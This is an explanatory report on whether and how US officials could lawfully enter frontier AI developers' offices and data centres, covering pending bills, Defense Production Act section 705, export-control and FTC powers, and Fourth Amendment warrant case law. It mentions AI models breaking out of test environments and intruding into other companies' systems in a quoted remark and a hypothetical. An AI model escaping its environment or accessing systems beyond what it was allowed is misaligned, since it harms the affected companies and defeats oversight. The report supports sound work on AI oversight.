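# On-site inspection of AI developers: consent, licensing conditions and warrant requirements

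## What does it mean to inspect an AI developer, and what could make it lawful?

On-site inspection of an AI developer means that government officials, or people acting for them, enter the company's offices or data centres to examine its systems, records or practices. US officials already inspect mines, gun dealers and ordinary workplaces this way. Current proposals concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Whether officials may enter depends on the US statutes that give an agency its powers and on the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

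The question became practical in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None is law, but under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation regime for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to permanent inspection because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, one of the act's three sponsors, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Democrats take control of Congress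 in January 2027 and may find some Republican allies, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), but President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

### What inspectors would look for

Developers make a model through a training run, in which software on thousands of chips adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the security of the weights is an obvious thing to inspect. Training also leaves behind code, logs of the run, and records of how much computing power the company gave each project.

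Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) say a thorough outside examiner needs access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. They consider testing the finished product insufficient, because a model can do harm while the company uses it only internally, and because the risk depends on the company's security and decision-making as well as on the model.

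*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, describes what inspectors would do on a visit. At a developer's offices, they would review code to confirm that the company runs only what it has permission to run. They would also check that it carries out its safety evaluations properly and has safeguards in place to keep its models from causing harm, and they would interview key staff about security and safety concerns. At a data centre, they would match chip identifiers against the declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs, confirm that total computing power stays under any agreed ceiling, look for signs of tampering, and examine the records of large training runs. Visits could be periodic, or could happen at short notice in response to a suspicion, as chemical weapons inspections can. Inspectors could also be on site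 all the time.

Wasil and colleagues had treaties between states in mind, where the consent that matters is a government's. A US agency could use their list of things to check when inspecting a US company, but it would need a different legal basis. They drew the list from published work on arms control and AI and from informal interviews with experts, and did not test it at a working data centre. They acknowledge that a developer could evade inspection by concealing code or by finishing the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer, and that a data centre operator could doctor the logs. Even if the operator is honest, a data centre inspection could probably reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips keep activity logs, which would require new rules for hardware.

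The data centre a developer uses often belongs to another company. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Amazon Web Services supplies computing infrastructure to other businesses. Amazon also develops its own models. Jayapal's proposal, a framework and not yet a bill, would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Ownership matters to an inspector because a developer cannot waive another company's rights in that company's building. An inspector who wants to see both the training records at the developer's office and the chips used for training may need permission from two companies, or warrants for two addresses.

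An agency could examine much of this material remotely, since a company can send it logs and policies and the agency can test a model over a network. Physical entry adds most when the evidence must stay on site, such as signs of hardware tampering or information the company considers too sensitive to let off the premises. For sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to a few members of the examining team under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Entry also helps with interviews. Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined violator might block employees from contacting the authorities, and they suggest regular in-person conversations as a remedy.

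### Document demands, remote testing and commissioned audits

People debating AI oversight often confuse on-site inspection with three other ways of examining a company. The four differ in who goes where and in what the company can refuse, and a statute that authorises one does not automatically authorise the others.

A document demand, such as a subpoena, orders a company to hand over records. The company's own staff collect the records and officials read them without entering the building, so officials see only what the company finds and sends. The Fourth Amendment still has some bearing, since it covers papers as well as places. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished hotel keepers for refusing to show the police their guest records, because it gave them no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first.

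In remote testing, outsiders probe a model from their own computers, using access the developer provides. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, have both tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. In the United States, it depends on the developer's agreement. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require a developer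 to give the National Security Agency its model, along with information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, for a 30-day review that the agency could extend by another 30 days. MeriTalk's description of the bill doesn't mention visits to the developer. Remote testers learn a good deal about how a model behaves, but much less about how the company guards its weights or treats an employee who raises an alarm.

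A commissioned audit rests on a contract. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. They had no right to approve the final public report, but each could redact the information it had supplied or withdraw silently at any point before approving that information's release. METR writes that maintaining good relations with the companies affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". An inspector with statutory powers would not have to bargain over access, but would have to obey constitutional limits that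 do not bind METR, a private organisation.

Government pressure has begun to make audits harder to distinguish from inspections. The accord that leading AI executives signed with Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, AP reports. The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Illinois will have annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The auditors under such schemes are private firms, but the more the government directs their work, the stronger the argument that they search on the government's behalf.

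The phrase "embedded evaluator" is similarly ambiguous. Under the SAFE AI Act, an embedded evaluator would be a government employee stationed inside a developer. Others use the phrase for private outsiders whom the company invites. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to give independent evaluators the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable work, and direct one-on-one conversations with staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would provide for independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An invited evaluator might see more than most inspectors would, but the Fourth Amendment applies when the government sends the visitor, regardless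 of how much the visitor sees.

### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It also limits warrants, the written orders by which a judge permits a search. A judge may issue one only on probable cause, which means roughly a good factual reason to expect that the search will find what officials are looking for. Someone must support the request under oath, and the warrant must specify the place to be searched and the things to be seized.

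Courts use two tests to decide whether officials have carried out a search, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes both. A search occurs if the government obtains information by physically intruding on a protected area, or if it violates an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable. An official who walks past the reception desk and onto an engineering floor to look around meets the physical test. An official who reads the company's confidential training logs remotely and without permission probably meets the privacy test. Typing questions into the developer's public chatbot is not a search, since any customer may do the same. A seizure, by contrast, occurs when officials meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of property, for instance by carrying off a server.

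A search must be reasonable, and CRS explains that this ordinarily requires a warrant based on probable cause, with some exceptions. Regulatory inspection law consists largely of those exceptions and a less demanding kind of warrant that the Supreme Court created for regulators.

The Fourth Amendment protects companies too, although its text does not mention businesses. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, an annotated guide to the case law, traces the modern rule to two Supreme Court decisions of 1967, one about a home and the other about a commercial warehouse. The Court rejected the view of some early courts that the Amendment applied only to criminal investigations, calling it "surely anomalous" to protect private property fully only when the government suspects its owner of a crime. Building inspectors now needed a warrant if the occupant objected. Business premises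 receive weaker protection than homes, however, and the Court has allowed the government "greater latitude" to inspect them without a warrant.

The Fourth Amendment binds federal, state and local government, and private people when they act as the government's agents. It does not limit a consultant whom a developer hires. METR's staff needed no warrant in 2026 because they were working under private agreements with the companies.

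### A statute and a constitutional ground

Officials need a statute that authorises them to enter a developer's premises against its wishes, and the entry must also satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The federal workplace safety law expressly let inspectors enter workplaces without a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that this violated the Amendment.

An agency that lacks a statute authorizing inspections cannot get that power from a judge. According to Justia's account of the same case, one purpose of an inspection warrant is to have a neutral officer establish that the inspection is reasonable and "properly authorized", and an agency without inspection powers has no authority to show. An executive order is a weak substitute for a statute, because a president can direct the agencies but generally cannot create a power over private companies that neither Congress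 nor the Constitution has supplied. The June 2026 order does not try to create one. With or without an inspection statute, officials may still ask a company to let them in, and the company may refuse.

Four grounds can satisfy the constitutional requirement:

- Consent: someone with authority over the premises voluntarily lets the officials in, and the officials stay within the terms of that permission.
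- An administrative warrant: a judge approves a regulatory inspection, typically because the agency chose the business under a general, neutral plan, and the agency need not suspect a violation.
- A criminal warrant: a judge finds probable cause to believe that a search of a particular place will turn up evidence of a crime.
- The closely regulated industry exception: in a few trades with a history of close government supervision, such as mining and firearms dealing, a statute with enough safeguards of its own can take the place of a warrant.

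Officials may also enter without a warrant in an emergency, as firefighters do. But once the fire is out and they have left, investigators generally need a warrant or consent to return and look for the cause. Emergency powers therefore offer little support for routine visits to an AI company.

Most inspections would probably take place by consent. In *Barlow's* the Court expected most businesses to admit inspectors without a warrant, and several frontier developers have publicly called for outside evaluators on their premises. But a developer that normally welcomes evaluators may refuse them after a serious incident, when an agency would most want to inspect.

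If Congress made inspection a condition of a licence to train or release advanced models, the government would still have to defend a warrantless visit on one of the four grounds above, because a licence or registration is not a separate ground. It could argue that the company consented when it took the licence, or that licensing, together with other supervision, had made AI development a closely regulated industry. A developer could contest either argument, and neither would matter unless the statute had given inspectors the power to enter.

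## Does any US law already let officials enter an AI developer's premises?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to a federal power to enter an AI developer's premises. The Act is a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and section 705 covers premises as well as records. Export-control officials, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and criminal investigators also have powers over AI developers, but only a judge's warrant reliably gets officials inside if the company refuses.

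### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president "make such inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property of" any person, including a company. The president may also require reports and take sworn testimony. All of these steps must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. Since 2003 the section has expressly covered studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Before an inspection, someone with authority must define its scope and purpose, and the government must confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data.

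Presidents have delegated this power to several agencies, and the Commerce Department matters most for AI. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, traces Commerce's share to a 2012 executive order. Commerce's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations provide for an "inspection authorization", which requires a company to let a Commerce representative interview its employees, read records where the company keeps them, and inspect its property. The authorization must describe in detail what the official wants to see. These rules belong to Commerce's system of priority orders, through which the government can make a supplier fill defence contracts before its other work, so they apply most naturally to a developer that holds such a contract.

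If a company refuses, Commerce can ask a court for an inspection warrant under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compulsory process*. Commerce can apply without telling the company, and can do so before any refusal if it has reason to expect one. The Act also allows the president to ask a federal court for an order enforcing compliance. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Section 705's own enforcement clause is narrower. It allows a court to order someone who defies a subpoena to testify or produce documents, but doesn't mention access to buildings.

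The main obstacle to using section 705 for AI safety is that officials may use it only for a purpose under the Act. The Act defines national defence broadly, and Bullock and colleagues note that the definition includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A study of whether AI developers could meet the military's needs would easily qualify, and it might include how well they protect their model weights from theft. It is harder to see which part of the Act an official would be administering by checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy.

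### Whether the Act is in force

The Defense Production Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Inside Government Contracts reported that most of its provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025. That November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and it later extended them to 30 September. A stopgap funding law, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026), set the current deadline. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported its signing in early September.

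The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. Congress could also pass another short extension. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists temporary measures lasting into early 2027 among the likely outcomes for the laws that expire on 11 December.

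If the Act did lapse, the government might still try to use section 705, which gives the president its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the expiry clause, in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, exempts only a few sections, and 705 is not among them. The government could argue that the specific two-year grant survives, and a company could answer that the grant expired with the section. Even on the government's reading, an inspection would have to help enforce or administer the Act or its regulations, so officials could inspect for little except conduct from before the lapse.

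A separate defence statute, the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, contains almost the same words. It lets the president inspect premises as needed to enforce or administer certain chapters of military law on the defence industrial base. This power does not depend on renewal of the Defense Production Act, but its purposes are narrower, so it would be a poor basis for inspecting a developer with no connection to defence work.

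### How the 2023 order used section 705

The Biden administration used section 705 on AI developers, but only to collect information. An executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to demand reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses. According to Bullock and colleagues, the reports covered training, the security of model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order didn't name section 705, but its wording and Commerce's later statements suggested that section 705 was its legal basis. Commerce had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024, without publishing a rule.

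In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule. It would have required companies that trained models with more than 10^26 calculations, or that had very large computing clusters, to report quarterly and answer follow-up questions. The proposal did not provide for site visits. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind it in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule.

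Bullock and colleagues thought the critics' argument that the Act exists to promote production, not to restrict it, was legally dubious, but they had their own doubts about the order. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, and had last surveyed AI in 1994, so requiring reports indefinitely on an "ongoing basis" was unusual. They also noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 even to using the section for peacetime surveys, as an intrusion on business owners and workers. A programme of regular visits would go further than the 2023 reports, and a court would probably be more sceptical of it. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, although section 705 expressly leaves some judgments to the president's discretion.

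Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing laws could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. They ranked the Defense Production Act as the most promising authority, partly because Commerce was already using it to track AI development. The order behind that use was later revoked, and Congress has since let the Act lapse once.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. It can affect a developer that never ships anything, because showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export (Bullock et al.). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the law.

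The Act lets the Commerce Secretary "require, inspect, and obtain books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to it. The Secretary may issue subpoenas, inspect and seize controlled items, and carry out inspections before granting an export licence. Commerce's agents may execute warrants and make arrests. The Act's list of what may be inspected does not include premises, although the equivalent section of the older Export Administration Act of 1979 did. If a company defies a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply.

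The Act lets officials inspect items covered by export rules, including the advanced chips in a data centre, but nothing in it exempts officials from the Fourth Amendment when they enter a private building to do so. If a company refused entry, agents would ordinarily ask a judge for a search warrant. They would also need an export-control reason, such as evidence that the company was diverting chips to a prohibited buyer or sharing controlled technology with one. Evidence that a model was unsafe would not be enough, because that is not an export violation.

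### Federal Trade Commission demands

The FTC can investigate a developer that may have deceived its customers, for instance by making false public claims about its safety testing. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, a written order to hand over documents or physical things, answer questions or testify. The company can ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and even an enforced demand does not authorise a search of the company's offices.

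The FTC can also order companies to file special reports for an industry study without suspecting a violation. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI investments and partnerships. Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC might use its powers to track AI development but was unlikely to use them for licensing.

An older provision of the FTC Act gives the agency's agents access, at reasonable times, to the "documentary evidence" of a company under investigation. Its wording is closer to a right of entry, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924). The FTC had sought wide access to tobacco companies' letters and contracts, and the Court refused to presume that Congress had authorised "fishing expeditions into private papers".

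### Criminal search warrants

A criminal search warrant is the firmest existing legal basis for entering an AI developer's premises without its consent. Agents with a warrant can force their way in if refused entry, and they can take or copy storage devices to examine later. The occupant need not be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed a search of a student newspaper's office for photographs of a crime that the newspaper had not committed. By the same reasoning, agents could search a cloud provider's data centre for evidence against a developer that rents computers there.

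A warrant is much less useful for supervision, because it requires a suspected crime. No federal law makes it a crime to train a dangerous model or to depart from a published safety policy. Investigators could look for export violations, lies to federal officials or computer intrusions. But if a model broke into another company's systems without its developer intending it, agents could struggle to show probable cause, because federal computer-crime law generally punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally. A warrant also covers a particular search, so it could not authorize an inspector to stay on site.

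### Why a power to investigate is not a power to force entry

Under most investigative statutes, an agency issues a demand, the company can object, and a judge decides whether to enforce it. The company keeps control of its building throughout and risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the judge.

Even a statute that expressly allows inspections may not allow officials to break in. In *Colonnade Catering v. United States* (1970), federal agents inspecting a caterer that sold alcohol broke the lock on its storeroom and took bottles. Congress had given the agents broad authority to inspect, but had made refusing them an offence punishable by a fine. The Supreme Court held that the agents could not use force without a warrant, because Congress had chosen the fine as the remedy for refusal.

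Section 705 also combines a power to inspect premises with a criminal penalty for wilful refusal. Commerce could not safely rely on the penalty alone, because in the 1967 warehouse case the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a business owner who had refused to admit an inspector without a warrant. That is probably why, under Commerce's rules, officials go to court after a refusal. The Act never mentions inspection warrants, but that may not matter much, because the workplace safety law in *Barlow's* did not mention them either and the Court still expected inspectors to obtain them.

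### What CAISI can demand

CAISI cannot demand anything from a developer, because no statute gives it power to issue subpoenas, enter premises or fine a company. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI companies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) described CAISI's "voluntary agreements" with developers in May 2026, just after CAISI announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside those with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that declines to sign breaks no law, and the June 2026 executive order did not change that.

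Other parts of Commerce do have compulsory powers. The department's rules under the Defense Production Act allow "a duly authorized representative" to carry out inspections, so the Secretary could perhaps appoint CAISI's technical staff for a particular visit. The staff would then be acting under section 705, subject to its limits, and a developer that had welcomed CAISI as a voluntary partner might become more guarded.

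### What could support entry now

Federal agents could enter a developer's offices or a data centre with a criminal search warrant to look for evidence of a specific crime, including export-control crimes, which Commerce's own agents can investigate. Commerce could also try to enter under section 705, at least until 11 December, to study the defence industry or check that a developer was honouring a priority contract. If the developer refused, Commerce would have to go to court. A judge might well grant a warrant for a narrow inspection with a clear defence purpose, but using the section to police AI safety would invite a serious legal challenge.

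The FTC could obtain a great deal of information without entering a developer's premises. None of these powers would plausibly support routine safety inspections or a government evaluator stationed inside an unwilling company. The government would need a new statute for those.

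## When must inspectors have a warrant to enter a business?

Inspectors need a warrant to enter the private parts of a business if the owner refuses to let them in, except in emergencies and in a few closely regulated trades. The Supreme Court developed this rule in four decisions between 1967 and 2015, and courts still enforce it.

In September 2026 a federal judge in Alabama temporarily blocked apparent Homeland Security policies that included raiding private construction sites without warrants, according to Mondaq's *Construction Workers Triumph Over ICE Policies*. The government had argued that a building site is like an open field, which officers may enter freely, but the judge found this unconvincing for fenced sites with "No Trespassing" signs and crews at work. A data centre under construction would presumably have the same protection.

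### A flat in San Francisco and a warehouse in Seattle

The rule begins with the Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court of the City and County of San Francisco* (1967). In 1963, during a routine annual inspection of an apartment building, the manager told a housing inspector that Camara, the ground-floor tenant, was living in part of the space he leased. The inspector believed that the building's permit did not allow this and demanded to inspect the space. Camara refused because the inspector had no warrant, and he refused again when inspectors returned twice more. The city then prosecuted him for refusing, an offence punishable by up to six months in jail.

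The Supreme Court held that Camara had a right to insist on a warrant and that the city could not convict him for doing so. The justices reasoned that someone who finds an inspector at the door cannot tell whether the law requires an inspection of those premises, how far the inspector may look, or whether the inspector has any authority. Camara could get answers only by refusing entry and risking a conviction. A judge could settle these questions in advance without reconsidering the city's decision to inspect the area. The justices also asked whether requiring warrants would frustrate the purpose of the inspections, and nobody had argued that it would.

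Camara lost his argument that a judge should issue a warrant only if the inspector had reason to suspect a violation in his particular home. The Court reasoned that a city can find hazards such as faulty wiring only by checking buildings routinely, and that even the occupant may not know about them. It weighed the need for the search against the intrusion. The public had long accepted these inspections, no other method was likely to work, and the inspectors were not looking for evidence of crime. Probable cause therefore exists if the building meets "reasonable legislative or administrative standards" for choosing what to inspect, such as the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood.

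The Supreme Court extended the rule to businesses on the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). See had refused to open his locked warehouse to a fire inspector making a citywide round of checks, and received a suspended fine of $100. The Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that an agency demanding a company's documents cannot punish a refusal until the company has had a chance to go to a judge, and saw no reason to give less protection against an official who wants to enter. It held that, without consent, officials may enter the parts of a business that are closed to the public only through a warrant procedure. The Court said it was not questioning licensing programmes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale, which bears on any law that would require an inspection before a developer could release a model.

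Businesses and inspectors may disagree about whether an area is closed to the public. In *Bradshaw Development, Inc. v. Washington State Department of Labor and Industries*, state safety inspectors followed a customer through the key-card door of a gym with a lit "open" sign, asked for consent to inspect, and left when the manager refused. The Washington Supreme Court held in November 2026 that this did not violate the Fourth Amendment, because the gym implicitly invited the public into its front area to make inquiries. An AI company's reception area might also count as open to the public, but its badge-controlled engineering floors, which have no walk-in customers, almost certainly would not.

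### Would warrants cripple inspections?

*Barlow's*, the case about the federal workplace safety law, began in September 1975, when an inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. Bill Barlow, the company's president, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and the agency's selection process had picked the company. Barlow refused to admit the inspector without a warrant, refused again when the Labor Department obtained a court order, and sued. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with Barlow by a vote of five to three.

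The government's main practical argument was that warrants would cripple enforcement, because an employer who refused entry could hide or fix violations before the inspector returned. The Supreme Court replied that most owners would let inspectors in, and that the government had shown no widespread pattern of refusals. The Labor Department's regulations already told inspectors to stop if an owner refused and to let their superiors go to court, and this had not crippled enforcement. The department could also get a warrant without telling the employer and return unannounced. Since it would not need to suspect a violation to get one, the Court doubted that the extra work would be unmanageable.

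The Court's prediction that most owners would cooperate was open to question, and the Court acknowledged that its own ruling might lead more of them to refuse. In 1967 Justice Clark, dissenting in both *Camara* and *See*, had cited a voluntary home inspection programme in Portland, Oregon, where occupants refused entry on 2,540 of 16,171 calls. Those were householders, who may value their privacy more than businesses do. Because there are so few frontier AI developers, one refusal would matter more, but an agency would also need far fewer warrants.

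The government also argued that Barlow had in effect consented, because the company did business in interstate commerce. The Court said this was consent only in a fictional sense, since almost every business affects interstate commerce. It added that Barlow had not opened the workshop to officials by letting employees work there. Employees may report what they see and the government may use their reports, but an inspector without a warrant has no more right to enter than any member of the public. So if an engineer tells an agency that a developer is skipping safety tests, the agency can use the tip to support a warrant application but cannot treat it as permission to enter.

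Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, thought the Court had weakened the Constitution's warrant requirements by allowing warrants without real probable cause. He would have asked only whether the inspections were reasonable, and thought they were. The majority answered that a warrant limits the discretion of officials in the field, who could otherwise decide whom to search and when.

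### Patel and the chance to object

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel keeper who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators and a lodging association sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the records on demand by five votes to four.

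The Supreme Court's main holding was that, unless there is consent, an emergency or something similar, the target of an administrative search must have an opportunity for precompliance review. Without that opportunity, the police could arrest a hotel keeper on the spot for refusing a search, even if they had already searched the register ten times a day for three months and found nothing wrong. The Court required only the opportunity, so a neutral decision-maker has to get involved only if the hotel keeper objects. It did not prescribe a form for the review, but suggested that officers could issue an administrative subpoena, which the hotel could challenge before an administrative law judge.

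Little wrote in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the decision would affect most government inspection programmes. But the decision did not replace the warrant rule for private premises, which the Court cited with approval. A law that let a developer object only to an administrative law judge would probably be safer from constitutional challenge when inspectors demand training logs than when they enter a data hall.

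The Court also held that hotels are not a closely regulated industry. In 45 years, it said, it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. Nothing inherent in running a hotel posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and ordinary rules on licences, taxes and hygiene did not amount to comprehensive regulation. If they did, the Court reasoned, citing a brief from Google, now a frontier AI developer, almost any business would qualify. Lower courts have since had to decide whether other industries can be added to the list. The Los Angeles ordinance would have failed even if hotels were closely regulated, partly because it did not limit which hotels the police could search or how often.

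The hotel owners won by challenging the ordinance as written, without having to prove that a particular search was unreasonable. A developer could challenge an AI inspection law in the same way, although the Court said such a challenge is unlikely to succeed if it is very unclear what the law authorises.

### How an agency gets an administrative warrant

An inspector normally asks for permission first. In *Camara* the Court expected officials to seek warrants only after a refusal, unless someone had complained or they had another good reason to enter immediately. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that tried to inspect Barlow's, sets out the steps after a refusal in its *Field Operations Manual*. A local director starts the warrant application with the approval of the Labor Department's lawyers. The lawyers need to know who refused entry, when and why, what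 earlier inspections found, why OSHA chose this workplace, and what the inspectors plan to do there, such as interview staff, take photographs or examine records.

The agency can show probable cause by presenting specific evidence of a violation, such as a credible complaint, or by showing that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The Court's example in *Barlow's* was a plan based on how employees are spread across industries in an area and how often inspectors should visit each part of it. The basis for the warrant also affects its scope. After a complaint, OSHA normally asks to see only the conditions complained of. It may seek a broader warrant if it has specific evidence of problems elsewhere in the workplace, or if the workplace is on a current list for comprehensive inspection.

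Before issuing a warrant, the judge checks that the inspection is reasonable, that a statute authorises it, and that it follows a plan with specific, neutral criteria. The Court noted that the government's application in Barlow's case said the visit was part of an inspection programme but didn't describe the programme or explain why it covered the company. The warrant must also tell the owner what the inspectors may examine, which the Court considered particularly important for documents. Much of the evidence at an AI developer would be logs and internal records, so a request for everything relevant to safety would risk being too broad.

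When an agency applies for a warrant, the judge usually hears only the agency's side. Lawyers call this an *ex parte* application. After a federal appeals court ruled that OSHA had given itself the power to apply this way without proper public comment, the agency took comments and explained its reasoning in *Obtaining Warrants on an Ex Parte Basis and Prior to Attempting Entry* (1980). Critics feared that judges would approve whatever OSHA asked for. OSHA answered that judges had refused some requests and narrowed others, and that an employer could challenge a warrant afterwards. Supporters described employers who shut down equipment when an inspector arrived and restarted it after the inspector left. An AI developer could stop a computing job or delete a log much faster than those employers could shut down equipment.

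OSHA inspectors normally start within 24 hours of receiving a warrant and must keep to its terms. State procedures can differ. Cal/OSHA's *Refusal of Entry* (1987) tells staff at California's workplace safety agency to apply to the superior court of the county where the workplace is. The warrant lasts up to 14 days, and the business gets 24 hours' notice unless the judge waives it. If the employer refuses entry despite the warrant, inspectors from both agencies leave and consult their lawyers, who can go back to court. OSHA can ask for a US marshal to accompany its inspectors, but only in unusual circumstances, such as when it expects violence or interference.

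Like a criminal warrant, an administrative warrant would be a poor fit for a government evaluator stationed inside a developer for months.

Immigration officers also use administrative warrants, which officials sign without going to a judge. According to Greenberg Traurig's *A Workplace Hypothetical*, these do not entitle agents to enter private areas of a workplace without the employer's consent. A Commerce Department warrant would not entitle inspectors to enter a data centre without consent either, unless a judge had signed it.

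### Why a Texas judge refused one

An agency needs an inspection statute before it asks for an administrative warrant, as a recent Texas case illustrates. On 27 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) such a warrant (*In re Sealed Search Warrant Application*, 2025). ICE wanted to search a private business, including its locked rooms, for people who might be in the country unlawfully, and to investigate whether the business made a practice of hiring them. Edison wrote that an agency may seek an administrative warrant "to execute a statutory grant of inspection authority". ICE relied instead on its general powers to question suspected immigrants and enforce immigration law. The judge concluded that the immigration statute did not authorise such warrants, and that ICE would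 have to use the criminal rules to search for people.

Edison also regarded the search as criminal in nature, because the employer could face criminal penalties. He found the application far too broad as well, because it would have let agents look anywhere for anyone they suspected, even though ICE had already identified particular employees.

The ruling has limited weight. It came from a single magistrate judge, and at least two federal appeals courts had allowed similar warrants in the 1980s, before Congress introduced penalties for employers in 1986. The government applied again, and Edison turned down the second, similar application on 9 June, Inside Privacy reports. The point about criminal penalties also fits awkwardly with *Camara*, where the Court allowed warrants without individual suspicion even though cities enforced their housing codes through the criminal courts. The difference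 may be that ICE openly wanted to investigate an employer for conduct that could be a crime, while housing inspectors were looking for unsafe buildings.

If Congress gave Commerce the power to inspect AI developers and made some violations criminal, the agency would be wise to use administrative warrants only to check compliance and to leave suspected crimes to prosecutors.

### An inspection of a training cluster

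Suppose Congress required companies to register computing clusters above a certain size and expressly allowed Commerce Department inspectors to enter them. The department publishes a plan to visit every registered cluster once a year, in random order. Under the plan, inspectors arrive in March at a cluster where a developer trains its models. Nobody suspects the developer of anything. The site manager refuses to let the inspectors in.

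The agency's lawyers apply to a federal magistrate judge. They attach the plan, the result of the draw, the date of the last visit and a sworn account of the refusal. They ask to compare the chips with the registered inventory, check for signs of tampering, and read the activity logs and records of large training runs since the last inspection. The judge asks whether the statute covers this cluster, whether the agency followed its own plan, and whether the list of records is specific enough, but not whether the developer has broken any rules. If the application also asked for "any other relevant files", the judge might strike out that request.

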